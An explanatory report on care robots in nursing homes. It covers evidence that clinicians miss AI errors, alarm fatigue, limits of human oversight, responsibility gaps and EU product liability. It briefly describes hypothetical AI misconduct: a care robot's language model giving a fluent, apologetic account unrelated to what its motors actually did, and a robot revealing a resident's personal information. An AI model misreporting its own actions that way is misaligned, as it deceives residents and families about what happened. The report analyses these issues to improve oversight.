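A care robot could have built-in protections, such as sensors that detect slipping within milliseconds, a harness that holds if the arms fail, and brakes that still grip in a power cut. The laboratory robot AIREC had no such reflex in its reported tests. Any built-in reflex would also need testing.

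### How often people miss a machine's errors

Checks before a lift work only if the person checking notices what is wrong. Most experiments on this tested written or on-screen advice, not robots, but they are the closest available evidence on whether a nurse would notice errors when approving a robot's proposal or interpreting its readings.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They reported less trust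 in the wrong recommendations, so some of them accepted advice they had doubts about.

This result doesn't show that the AI caused all those mistakes. No one judged the cases without AI, the participants came from a paid online panel and nobody checked their credentials, and nurses don't normally diagnose patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why a comparison matters. Physicians' own first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. Some cases lead both physicians and AI to the same wrong diagnosis, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

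Studies with stronger designs do find harm from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 physicians to ChatGPT advice that was either unaltered or deliberately wrong in three of six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult it. Diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in the group that received the errors. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, so training alone didn't protect them.

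The closest experiment to a monitoring robot is by Morey, Rayo and Woods. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten remotely monitored patients, with and without AI predictions of an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Notes on the patient's data that contradicted the prediction barely helped, because the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else on the screen.

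Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by half as much across all participants.

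The lowest rate comes from a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI output in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The 560 include the assessments in which the AI was right, so 7% understates how often experts gave in to a wrong output. Even so, making their own estimate first probably helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

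Having people approve AI drafts looks no safer. In a study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to patients' messages, some containing planted errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed two thirds of the errors on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

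Researchers deliberately set these error rates far higher than a buyer should accept in a real product, to get enough data. More accurate products will give overseers fewer errors to miss, but may also make them less watchful. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites experiments in which lay participants agreed with a system about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate.

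#### Trusting a robot that has just failed

A robot's physical presence can also lead people to trust it too much. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions out instead of leaving the way they came in, although half had just seen it guide them badly. The participants weren't caregivers and the setting was unfamiliar, so nurses on their own ward might do better. Still, the result suggests that people who have seen a robot fail may keep relying on it.

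#### Alarms

A system can also warn too often. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five American intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent. Experts reviewed 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

Nursing homes have fewer monitors, but serious events are also rarer there. At the rate in the French camera trial, the example home would have about 63 falls a year. If each resident's sensor gave one false alarm a week, a hypothetical rate, staff would also answer 2,080 false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 34 would be real, even if the sensors detected every fall. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a nursing review, found that accurate tools brought no benefit when they added to alert fatigue.

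Making a system quieter can lead staff to miss more problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people act on an automated system's wrong advice and also overlook problems it fails to flag. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withholds some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. A nurse whose monitoring robot raises no alerts overnight may reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing is the matter.

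#### Lost skill

An overseer also needs enough skill to take over from the robot. The best-known evidence that such skill can decline comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports that, in procedures done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

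The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that few studies mentioned loss of skill and none had systematically tested it over time. Care assistants who haven't lifted a resident by hand for six months will probably be out of practice when the robot breaks down.

### Does requiring an overseer do more harm than good?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly cannot do the supervising these policies expect. It also argues that, by suggesting someone is in control, the policies legitimise flawed systems and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

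Green wrote about government algorithms, but the argument applies easily to care homes. A manager who doubts that a lifting robot is safe may buy it anyway because a care assistant will stand beside it. If a resident falls, the assistant can be blamed for failing to oversee the robot, even though no one could have reacted in time. In that case, the oversight rule has made the robot easier to buy without making the lift any safer.

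The reply is that these experiments show how badly oversight works when nobody has designed it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomised 72 physicians trained in using AI, all of whom could consult ChatGPT advice that was wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the combined ratings of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points. Wording can matter too. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images with an AI's help. On the images the AI got wrong, people made errors 29% of the time when they knew nothing about its accuracy, 20% when told it was 80% correct, and 13% when told it was 20% wrong.

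Both sides could agree to test overseers by planting errors and counting how many each one catches before the care provider relies on her. Staff could set up lifts with a mannequin and leave the wheels unlocked, put one strap in the wrong place, or enter the weight of a different resident. If an overseer catches all 29 of 29 planted errors, the provider can be 95% confident that she catches at least 90% of errors of that kind, because someone who caught only 90% would have just under a 5% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹). The test would take a few days per person, compared with months for a trial. It would overstate her performance if she knew she was being tested, so the provider should spread the errors over ordinary shifts, including the end of the night.

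Green's criticism applies wherever nobody runs such a test. It also applies when the overseer catches errors but can't act on them, for example because refusing a lift puts her behind schedule and her manager complains. An overseer needs protected time and the authority to say no, and a home that can't provide both should not count her as a safeguard.

### When the overseer is the patient or a relative

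At home there may be no trained person to oversee the robot. The Hungarian family caregivers whom Vágvölgyi and colleagues interviewed gave care for less than a fifth of the week. Even in the American community Stegner and Mutlu studied, one caregiver was on call at night for 85 independent-living apartments.

The patient is often the person left to oversee the robot, and illness can weaken the abilities that oversight requires. Someone with dementia can agree to an exercise video, as the man who lives with the robot Stretch 4 does, but may not notice when the robot reminds them twice about the same pill. Columbia DBMI reports that laypeople are more likely than physicians to let an AI's explanation replace their own thinking.

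Some patients may be unable to oversee an AI system because they don't know they are using one. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes chatbots in Ghana that collect symptoms by phone and recommend whether to seek care, with no clinician involved. Users may be unable to tell that an AI made the recommendation, how confident the AI was, or how to challenge the advice. The owner of a care robot that gives health advice at home is in much the same position.

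Relatives can oversee from a distance, but their control may reduce the patient's own. In the Canadian care homes that Hung and colleagues studied, residents with dementia didn't have to do anything to receive a call through the telepresence robot. This made calls easy but removed the residents' chance to decline them.

Physical robots are harder to oversee because someone has to finish the task after stopping the robot. An 80-year-old woman may press the stop button as soon as her husband cries out, but be unable to lower him from the robot's arms. A lifting robot for the home would need a manual way to lower the person that takes little strength, and a direct line to someone who can arrive quickly. A home-care agency could supervise such robots remotely, but its staff might be 20 minutes away by car.

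The AI Act also places no user duties on people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a daughter who buys a robot for her father has no duties under Article 26. An agency that places one in his home professionally does have them, if the robot is high-risk and the article covers it.

Oversight at home is therefore safest when it doesn't depend on quick judgement. Hung and colleagues mention two robots, Lizz and Misty, which gave older people at home reminders that their caregivers had set beforehand. A nurse could approve a reminder schedule once and review the record every week. A robot that makes its own physical or medical decisions needs stronger evidence before it enters a home than it would need in a hospital, because no staff are nearby.

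### Can oversight replace clinical validation?

Oversight reduces harm in proportion to the share of errors it catches. If a robot makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of its acts, and the overseer catches a fraction c of those errors in time, dangerous errors reach residents in a fraction p × (1 − c) of its acts. Tajima's simulation of nurses using AI advice relies on a similar multiplication, but he calibrated it on laypeople's predictions of speed-dating results, so his thresholds are only illustrative.

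For the example home's 58,400 transfers a year, the formula gives:

| Robot's error rate | Falls a year, no overseer | Overseer catches half | Overseer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 58 | 29 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

A home that knows how good its overseer is still knows little about its risk of falls unless it also knows which row its robot belongs to. An excellent overseer cuts falls tenfold, but the fall rates of the robots in the first and last rows differ a thousandfold. The columns also overstate the benefit of oversight for lifting, since nobody can catch a sudden drop in time. A check before the lift can catch a misplaced strap, but not a motor that will fail halfway up.

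Oversight also addresses only a robot's safety, whereas clinical validation tests both safety and effectiveness. A nurse can stop a companion robot from upsetting a resident, but she can't tell by watching whether it relieves depression. Finding that out requires a comparison group, as it did with PARO, the robotic seal.

How much clinical validation oversight can replace depends on the robot's task. For a delivery robot that carries linen, a remote supervisor and a log may be enough. A monitoring robot could go into use before a full trial if nurses keep doing their normal rounds and record their own judgement before they look at its readings, although the robot would then save them little time. For a robot that lifts people and decides its own movements, oversight can make testing safer but cannot replace it.

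Evidence about the robot alone wouldn't be enough either. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, including when the AI performs badly. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found only two evaluations of nurses and AI working together in live care. A trial of a lifting robot should therefore include the caregivers who will use it, at the home's actual staffing levels, and report how many of the robot's mistakes they caught.

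## Why blame can fall on no one or on the wrong person

Even a robot that did well in such a trial would eventually hurt a resident, and her family would ask whose fault it was. They might be told that everyone had done their job properly, or that the care assistant beside the robot was to blame, although she could not have prevented the injury.

### When we blame people

Most philosophers agree on at least three conditions for blaming someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to know that harm might follow, and been free to act differently. In a care home, control and freedom are often both missing, as when a manager tells a care assistant to use a robot that she can't stop in time.

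Ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to find out. A nurse who gives penicillin without reading the chart can't defend herself by saying she didn't know about the allergy. How much someone has to find out depends on their role. We expect the company that wrote a robot's software to inspect it, but we don't expect that of a care assistant.

Blame can be hard to assign even when a machine does not learn. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had got used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Leveson and Turner analysed the accidents and found it hard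 to blame any single person, because each mistake might have been harmless without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, but it does not excuse anyone, since many of the people involved could have acted differently.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines create a deeper problem, in which even a perfect investigation might find nobody to blame. The argument has four steps:

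1. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if they can predict and control the machine.
3. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that they cannot predict, even in principle.
4. Holding them responsible for that behaviour is therefore unfair.

The machine can't be blamed either, so society must give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

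The argument excuses a company only for faults that were unpredictable in principle, so it doesn't cover a fault that another month of testing could have found. Many care robots also stop learning before they reach a resident. The laboratory robot AIREC learned its lifts in simulation and then replayed them unchanged. Engineers may not understand why such a robot moves as it does, but they can repeat the same lift many times and count the failures.

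Someone can be to blame for an accident without having predicted that particular accident. A manufacturer can't know which resident its robot will drop, but it can estimate how often the robot drops people, and it can be wrong to sell a robot that drops them often. Matthias's argument fits conversational robots better, because nobody can list everything a resident might ask, and the supplier may replace the language model after the tests.

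Matthias, a former programmer, seems to have come to see the problem as partly about power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that society can't close the gap without taking on the big technology companies and wealthy people who "can afford to ignore every rule".

### A careful programmer, an unlucky nurse and a robot's mistake

*From NAO to Super Pepper* (Kropf, 2026) applies the conditions for blame to three hypothetical cases ("careful programmer", "unlucky nurse" and "robot mistake"). Kropf, a medical ethicist at the University of Graz, concludes that current robots lack the control, knowledge and intention that moral responsibility requires. But holding the people involved responsible also seems a burden. We can see why by imagining a case of each kind in the example home.

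A programmer tests the lifting software on every case in the safety standard and adds several of her own. Months later, a resident with a rare muscle condition stiffens halfway through a lift and slides out of the robot's arms. The programmer controlled the software but had no reason to expect this. The company may still be to blame, however careful its programmer was. If it tested the robot only on mannequins to save money, it had a duty to find out more.

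A nurse checks the straps, the wheels and the resident's consent, then starts lifting the resident with a robot. A motor fails and the resident falls. In the next room, a colleague makes the same checks with an identical robot, and nothing goes wrong. The nurse caused the fall in the sense that she pressed the button, but she did the same things as her colleague. If both had skipped the checks, they would have been equally careless, even though only one resident would have been injured.

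Suppose a delivery robot misreads a door number and brings one resident's tablets to another, who takes them. The pharmacist packed the right tablets and the staff followed the instructions. The robot made the error, but it had no understanding that the tablets could hurt anyone. To find a person to blame, we have to go back to whoever decided that the robot could hand over medicines without a nurse checking the name.

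In each of these cases, the gap seems larger than it is if we look only at the moment of the accident. Someone chose the tests, the motor's maintenance schedule and the robot's tasks. If those choices were good, the injury is nobody's fault, but we can't tell until we have examined them.

Kropf also argues that future superintelligent care robots might themselves bear moral responsibility and so fill the gap. This doesn't help with current robots, which Kropf says don't meet the conditions for it.

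### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias's responsibility gap is several problems. These problems have legal and organisational causes as well as technical ones, and can arise with machines that don't learn. The care examples here are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in care |
|---|---|---|
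| Blame ("culpability") | Anyone who meets the conditions for blame | A robot drops a resident after everyone has tested, maintained and used it properly |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own actions to one another | A nurse sends a resident to hospital because a monitoring robot gave her a high risk score, and can't tell the daughter what the score means |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A town uses software to decide who gets a care robot instead of a home visit, and can't tell the council why one man lost his visits |
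| Active responsibility | People who know their duties regarding the machine and are able and willing to carry them out | Everyone on the night shift assumes that someone else is watching the robot's alerts |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If a court found the manufacturer at fault for a fall, the family would have someone to blame, but the night shift might still be ignoring the alerts. The gap in active responsibility is probably the most urgent in a care home, because the manager can address it before anybody gets hurt.

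Clinical validation would help the nurse in the second row only a little. If she knew that residents with high scores often fell seriously ill within two days, she could justify sending this one to hospital, but she still couldn't explain why this resident's score was high.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers want to prevent these gaps by requiring "meaningful human control", a standard that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. Baum and colleagues draw on this standard in their work on oversight and explain its two conditions, tracking and tracing.

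Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. If a resident cries out in pain during a lift, a robot that tracks her reasons for wanting to stop will stop or slow down, whereas AIREC's replayed movements would have continued.

Some reasons are immediate, such as the wish to stop now, while others are broader, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a robot that lifts a resident smoothly every morning could respond well to each request but undermine her physiotherapist's plan for her to stand up by herself as often as she can.

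Tracing means that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and can take moral responsibility for it. Having someone in the room doesn't guarantee this. The care assistant ready to press the stop button may know nothing about how the robot balances a load, and the engineer who does know may have left the company.

Meaningful human control therefore differs from human oversight. A reminder robot could meet both conditions without anybody watching it, if it follows a schedule that a nurse wrote, understands and can change.

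The standard doesn't specify whose reasons count. In the Swiss nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel studied, residents wanted to be free to walk back from therapy alone, but one caregiver put safety first. A robot can't act on both wishes, so somebody has to choose between them.

Tracing is also hard to satisfy without clinical validation. An engineer may know how a lifting robot works and still not know how often it would drop frail residents. If no one knows that, probably no one understands the robot's capabilities in the way that matters most to the people it lifts.

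### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

A care assistant who has to watch a lifting robot could easily be blamed for an accident she had little power to prevent. She is at the bedside, her name is on the rota, and the stop button makes it look as if she was in control. Her employer and the manufacturer both benefit if the accident is blamed on her slow reaction.

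An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 nursing assistants in five facilities in Chengdu, China, for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*. The assistants asked whether a missed alarm would count as their fault, and they expected families to blame the facility. Fifteen of them worked 12 or 14 hours a day, and 25 had only four days off a month, so missed alarms are easy to imagine. Their fears were mostly about robots that the facilities had yet to introduce, and they don't show how often employers blame staff unfairly.

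*Care ethics and the transformation of care* extends Elish's idea to cases in which no machine fails. It argues that when designers, clinicians and institutions all share responsibility, a robot can work as designed while a particular resident's need goes unnoticed because it is nobody's specific concern. For example, a companion robot might keep a grieving woman occupied every afternoon while no one notices that she has stopped eating. This seems closer to a gap in active responsibility than to a crumple zone, since nobody takes the blame.

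Developers, care organisations and clinicians can each find reasons to hold someone else responsible. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States, including developers, researchers, clinicians and people who introduce AI systems into health care. The interviews were about "agentic" health-care AI, meaning software that is supposed to carry out multi-step tasks with little help. Almost all the interviewees said that current systems need human oversight, and one put the systems' autonomy at "0%", although companies market them as able to act alone.

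Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe the result as an "accountability vacuum". Developers say their product is only a tool, and the organisations that use it point to marketing claims of autonomy. Clinicians remain liable whether they follow the software's advice or ignore it. One interviewee, a biomedical engineering professor, said surgeons may distrust a tool because "they are on the hook".

The vacuum is more the researchers' interpretation than something they observed. They asked about definitions, trust and oversight, but didn't follow an actual accident to see who blamed whom. Their interviewees also worked with software, not care robots. Still, the mismatch they describe could easily occur in a nursing home. A company can advertise a robot that "works independently" and write in the manual that trained staff must supervise it at all times. After a fall, the company could cite the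 manual to blame the staff.

### Is the gap a real problem?

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in these gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they matter. Daniel Tigard goes further. He argues that if we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and a machine isn't the kind of thing we can blame, then blame has no proper target and there is no gap.

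Danaher (2022) even argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two residents call for help at once and only one assistant is on duty, the resident she leaves waiting may suffer, and she may feel guilty for years. If a robot decided whom to help first, nobody would have to feel that guilt.

The example also shows the danger, because the manager who put one assistant on the shift would escape the guilt too. Aside from such tragic choices, Tigard is right that an accident can be nobody's fault. Medicine accepts that patients sometimes die after good treatment, and it can do so because someone has usually checked whether the treatment was good.

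People may want to punish someone even when no one deserves it, though. Danaher calls this a "retribution gap" and warns that it could lead to scapegoating. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tested reactions in the United States, Japan and Germany to a story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine responsible, and they partly excused the humans. If families reacted the same way to a care robot, they would blame the care assistant less than Elish's idea suggests. But a distant military commander is in a very different position from a care assistant at the bedside, so the result may not carry over.

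### Taking responsibility without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener distinguishes answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. Answering for a harm means giving the people affected one's reasons for acting. Kiener thinks someone can owe them this without having done anything wrong, and can also take on the obligation voluntarily, even after the harm has happened, by saying so, much as people give consent.

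Baum, Kiener and colleagues say this duty comes from having had an earlier chance to take precautions. The manager of the example home chose the robot, its tasks and the staffing. She could have chosen otherwise, so she owes the family an explanation of a fall even if each choice was reasonable. On this view, several people may owe an explanation for an accident that was nobody's fault.

This is more modest than an idea from the debate about military robots, that whoever activates a machine accepts blame in advance for whatever it does. That would be risky in care homes, because staff can be pressured to volunteer. If a new assistant signs a form on her first day accepting responsibility for the robot, the home has only arranged for her to take the blame for a machine she doesn't control. Only someone with the power to withdraw the robot should be able to accept blame this way.

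Explanations alone may not satisfy a family. Accountability also includes consequences, so a manager who explains every fall sympathetically but changes nothing has given the family only part of it.

Responsibility can also be joint. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) points out that committees of experts make many high-risk medical decisions, so tracing a harm to one doctor or programmer oversimplifies what happened. It calls for those involved in health-care AI to take on responsibility together and voluntarily. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) also favours joint accountability, partly to avoid scapegoating. In its framework, those involved share information and explain their decisions to each other. Software that can explain its outputs helps them do so but isn't enough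 by itself.

Joint responsibility is fairer to the care assistant, but it can recreate the problem of many hands. If the manufacturer, the home and the software supplier are all responsible, each can wait for the others to call the family. Joint responsibility works only if the family has one person to ask who can get answers from everyone else.

### Could the robot answer?

In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) gives the example of NAO, a small humanoid robot that chairs a discussion in a care home and reveals personal information about a resident called Tom. Kropf argues that Tom may ask NAO to explain itself, because its action affected his interests. But blaming NAO would be pointless, since it feels no remorse and can't meaningfully accept punishment.

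Kropf's argument rests on the idea that we can ask for explanations before we know whether anyone meant harm. If the robot Pepper bumps into a nurse, who then bumps into a patient holding hot coffee, the patient may reasonably ask the nurse what happened, and the answer may show that the nurse isn't to blame. Kropf sees no reason to limit such questions to humans, as long as the answer reflects the processes that guided the action. But robots can't yet be sincere in the full sense, which would require reflection and moral commitment.

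Even this modest standard is hard for many current robots to meet. The language model usually doesn't control the robot's movements, so a resident who asked why the robot had let go of her might get a fluent, apologetic answer unrelated to what its motors had done. Her family would learn more from a record of the grip sensor readings.

*Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (2026), an article on the ethics of caring, takes the opposite view, that robots only carry out programmed functions and responsibility therefore stays with caregivers, designers and institutions. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Kropf also denies that robots are accountable. The University of Graz's *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026) summarises a related article, which argues that robots can be suitable targets of "thin blame" without being moral agents. The practical danger with all such proposals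 is that a care home might let the robot apologise instead of apologising itself.

### When nobody has tested the robot

When a care robot has had no clinical validation, the people involved may not have done what they reasonably could, contrary to the assumption in much of the debate. Someone decided to sell it and someone decided to use it, and both could have known that nobody had tested it on people like the residents.

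Validation determines how much of Matthias's gap remains. Even a lifting robot that passed the 30,000-transfer test could cause about six falls a year in the example home. If that rate compares well with lifting by hand, those falls might be nobody's fault. With an untested robot, nobody can tell whether a fall was unavoidable or caused by a defect that a trial would have revealed.

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist, since a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that the problem is instead a "control gap", which occurs when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. On this view, the central issue is the robot's actual risk, which we measure through validation.

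Some people connected with an untested robot are more to blame than others. The manufacturer knows which tests it skipped. The manager who bought the robot could have asked about testing, but she may have been short of care workers and may have taken the CE mark for proof of clinical testing, and the law allowed the sale. She therefore has a better excuse than the manufacturer, though anyone buying a robot to lift frail people should probably ask how much it has been tested on them. The care assistant usually had no say in the purchase, so she deserves the least blame.

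A manager's ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse over time. At 160 transfers a day, a robot that drops one resident in 1,000 transfers will have its first fall after about six days on average. Suppose the example home has three falls in its first 30 days, or 4,800 transfers. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of falls would be 0.48, and the chance of three or more would be about 1.3%. A manager who carries on as before can no longer say she had no reason to doubt the robot.

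Someone who uses an untested robot carelessly is equally at fault whether or not anyone falls. If two care homes buy the same robot without asking whether it was tested and only one has an accident, both managers made the same mistake, but families and newspapers will notice only the manager whose home had the accident.

Using an untested robot is not always wrong, because somebody has to go first. A trial also exposes residents to unknown risks, but the residents or their representatives have agreed to it, extra staff are present, and someone is counting the falls and can stop the trial. A manager who simply buys the robot may expose residents to similar risks for the first month without finding out how large those risks are.

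## Who must pay when a resident is hurt

The rules on compensation only partly follow moral blame. After a fall, a family can need money for a wheelchair and months of extra nursing even if they accept that nobody was to blame.

### A fall after an update

Suppose the example home starts using a new transfer robot in mid-March 2027. The manufacturer is outside the European Union and sells through an importer inside it. Another company writes the software that controls the arms. By mid-September, the robot has done about 30,000 lifts without a fall, and the manufacturer sends an update over the internet to make lifts quicker. Eight days later, a care assistant reports that the left arm dipped during a lift. The manager is short of staff and keeps the robot in use. Three weeks after the update, the arm gives way and an 84-year-old resident falls and breaks her hip. The nurse beside the robot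 had checked the straps and wheels but pressed the stop button too late.

The resident can bring two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person or company in the same position, and hurt her as a result. In a strict product liability claim, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer that tested diligently can still lose a strict liability claim, but not if its robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

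| Defendant | Kind of claim in the EU | What she must prove | Effect of missing clinical validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Strict liability | Defect, injury and causal link | Small after a sudden drop, large if the harm was slow |
| Software supplier | Strict liability | That its program was defective and made the robot defective | The same |
| Importer | Strict liability, if the manufacturer is outside the EU | The same as against the manufacturer | The same |
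| Care provider | Usually negligence, under national law | A careless decision about the robot, and that it led to the fall | May help to show careless buying, but other homes bought the same robot |
| Nurse | Negligence | That a competent nurse would have acted differently and prevented the fall | Tends to protect her, since she could not know how the robot would fail |

### The manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets new EU rules on strict liability and replaces a directive from 1985. It originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this to "after 8 December". The relevant date is when someone first supplied the individual robot in the Union. If the importer had sold this one to a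 wholesaler in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, even though the home bought it in 2027.

An update can bring an old robot under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that any "substantial modification or update" may do so, but the directive's own text is narrower. A software change counts as a new product only if it is a substantial modification, which roughly means that it changes what the product does in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and makes the product more dangerous. An update that makes the robot lift faster might qualify, but one that gives it a new voice would not.

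Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, so a transfer robot must be safe for frail people with stiff joints. They also consider foreseeable use, including an operator's lapses of concentration. A warning in the manual can't make an unsafe robot safe. The manufacturer would probably issue another update after the accident, but that alone wouldn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

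Manufacturers could once defend a case like this one by showing that the robot was sound when it left the factory. Article 11 keeps that defence except when the defect is within the manufacturer's control and comes from software, an update or a missing safety update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. It isn't obliged to supply them, and it may escape liability if it sent a safety update that the home failed to install.

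Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. According to the recitals, people legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. This closes much of the gap that Andreas Matthias described, though for compensation rather than blame.

#### Proving the defect

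The resident knows that she fell, but the manufacturer has the test results and the robot's logs. She can't learn much from one home's statistics. In the three weeks after the update, the robot made 3,360 lifts. Even at the old rate of one fall per 10,000 lifts, the chance of at least one fall would be about 29%. Records from 50 homes that installed the same update would cover 168,000 lifts. About 17 falls would be expected at the old rate, so 34 would be strong evidence that the update made falls more frequent.

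Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents the company must compile from existing data. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany goes further by letting courts also order third parties such as suppliers, software companies and supervisory authorities to disclose evidence, although a third party's refusal doesn't count against the manufacturer.

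She still has the burden of proof, but under Article 10 a court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

A robot arm that gives way in mid-lift looks like an obvious malfunction, like the exploding glass bottle that the European Parliament and Council give as an example. When an obvious malfunction causes the injury, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the defect is established and the injury is of a kind it typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that someone had entered the wrong weight for the resident.

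If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the resident only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that it is or explain how the robot's software works. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

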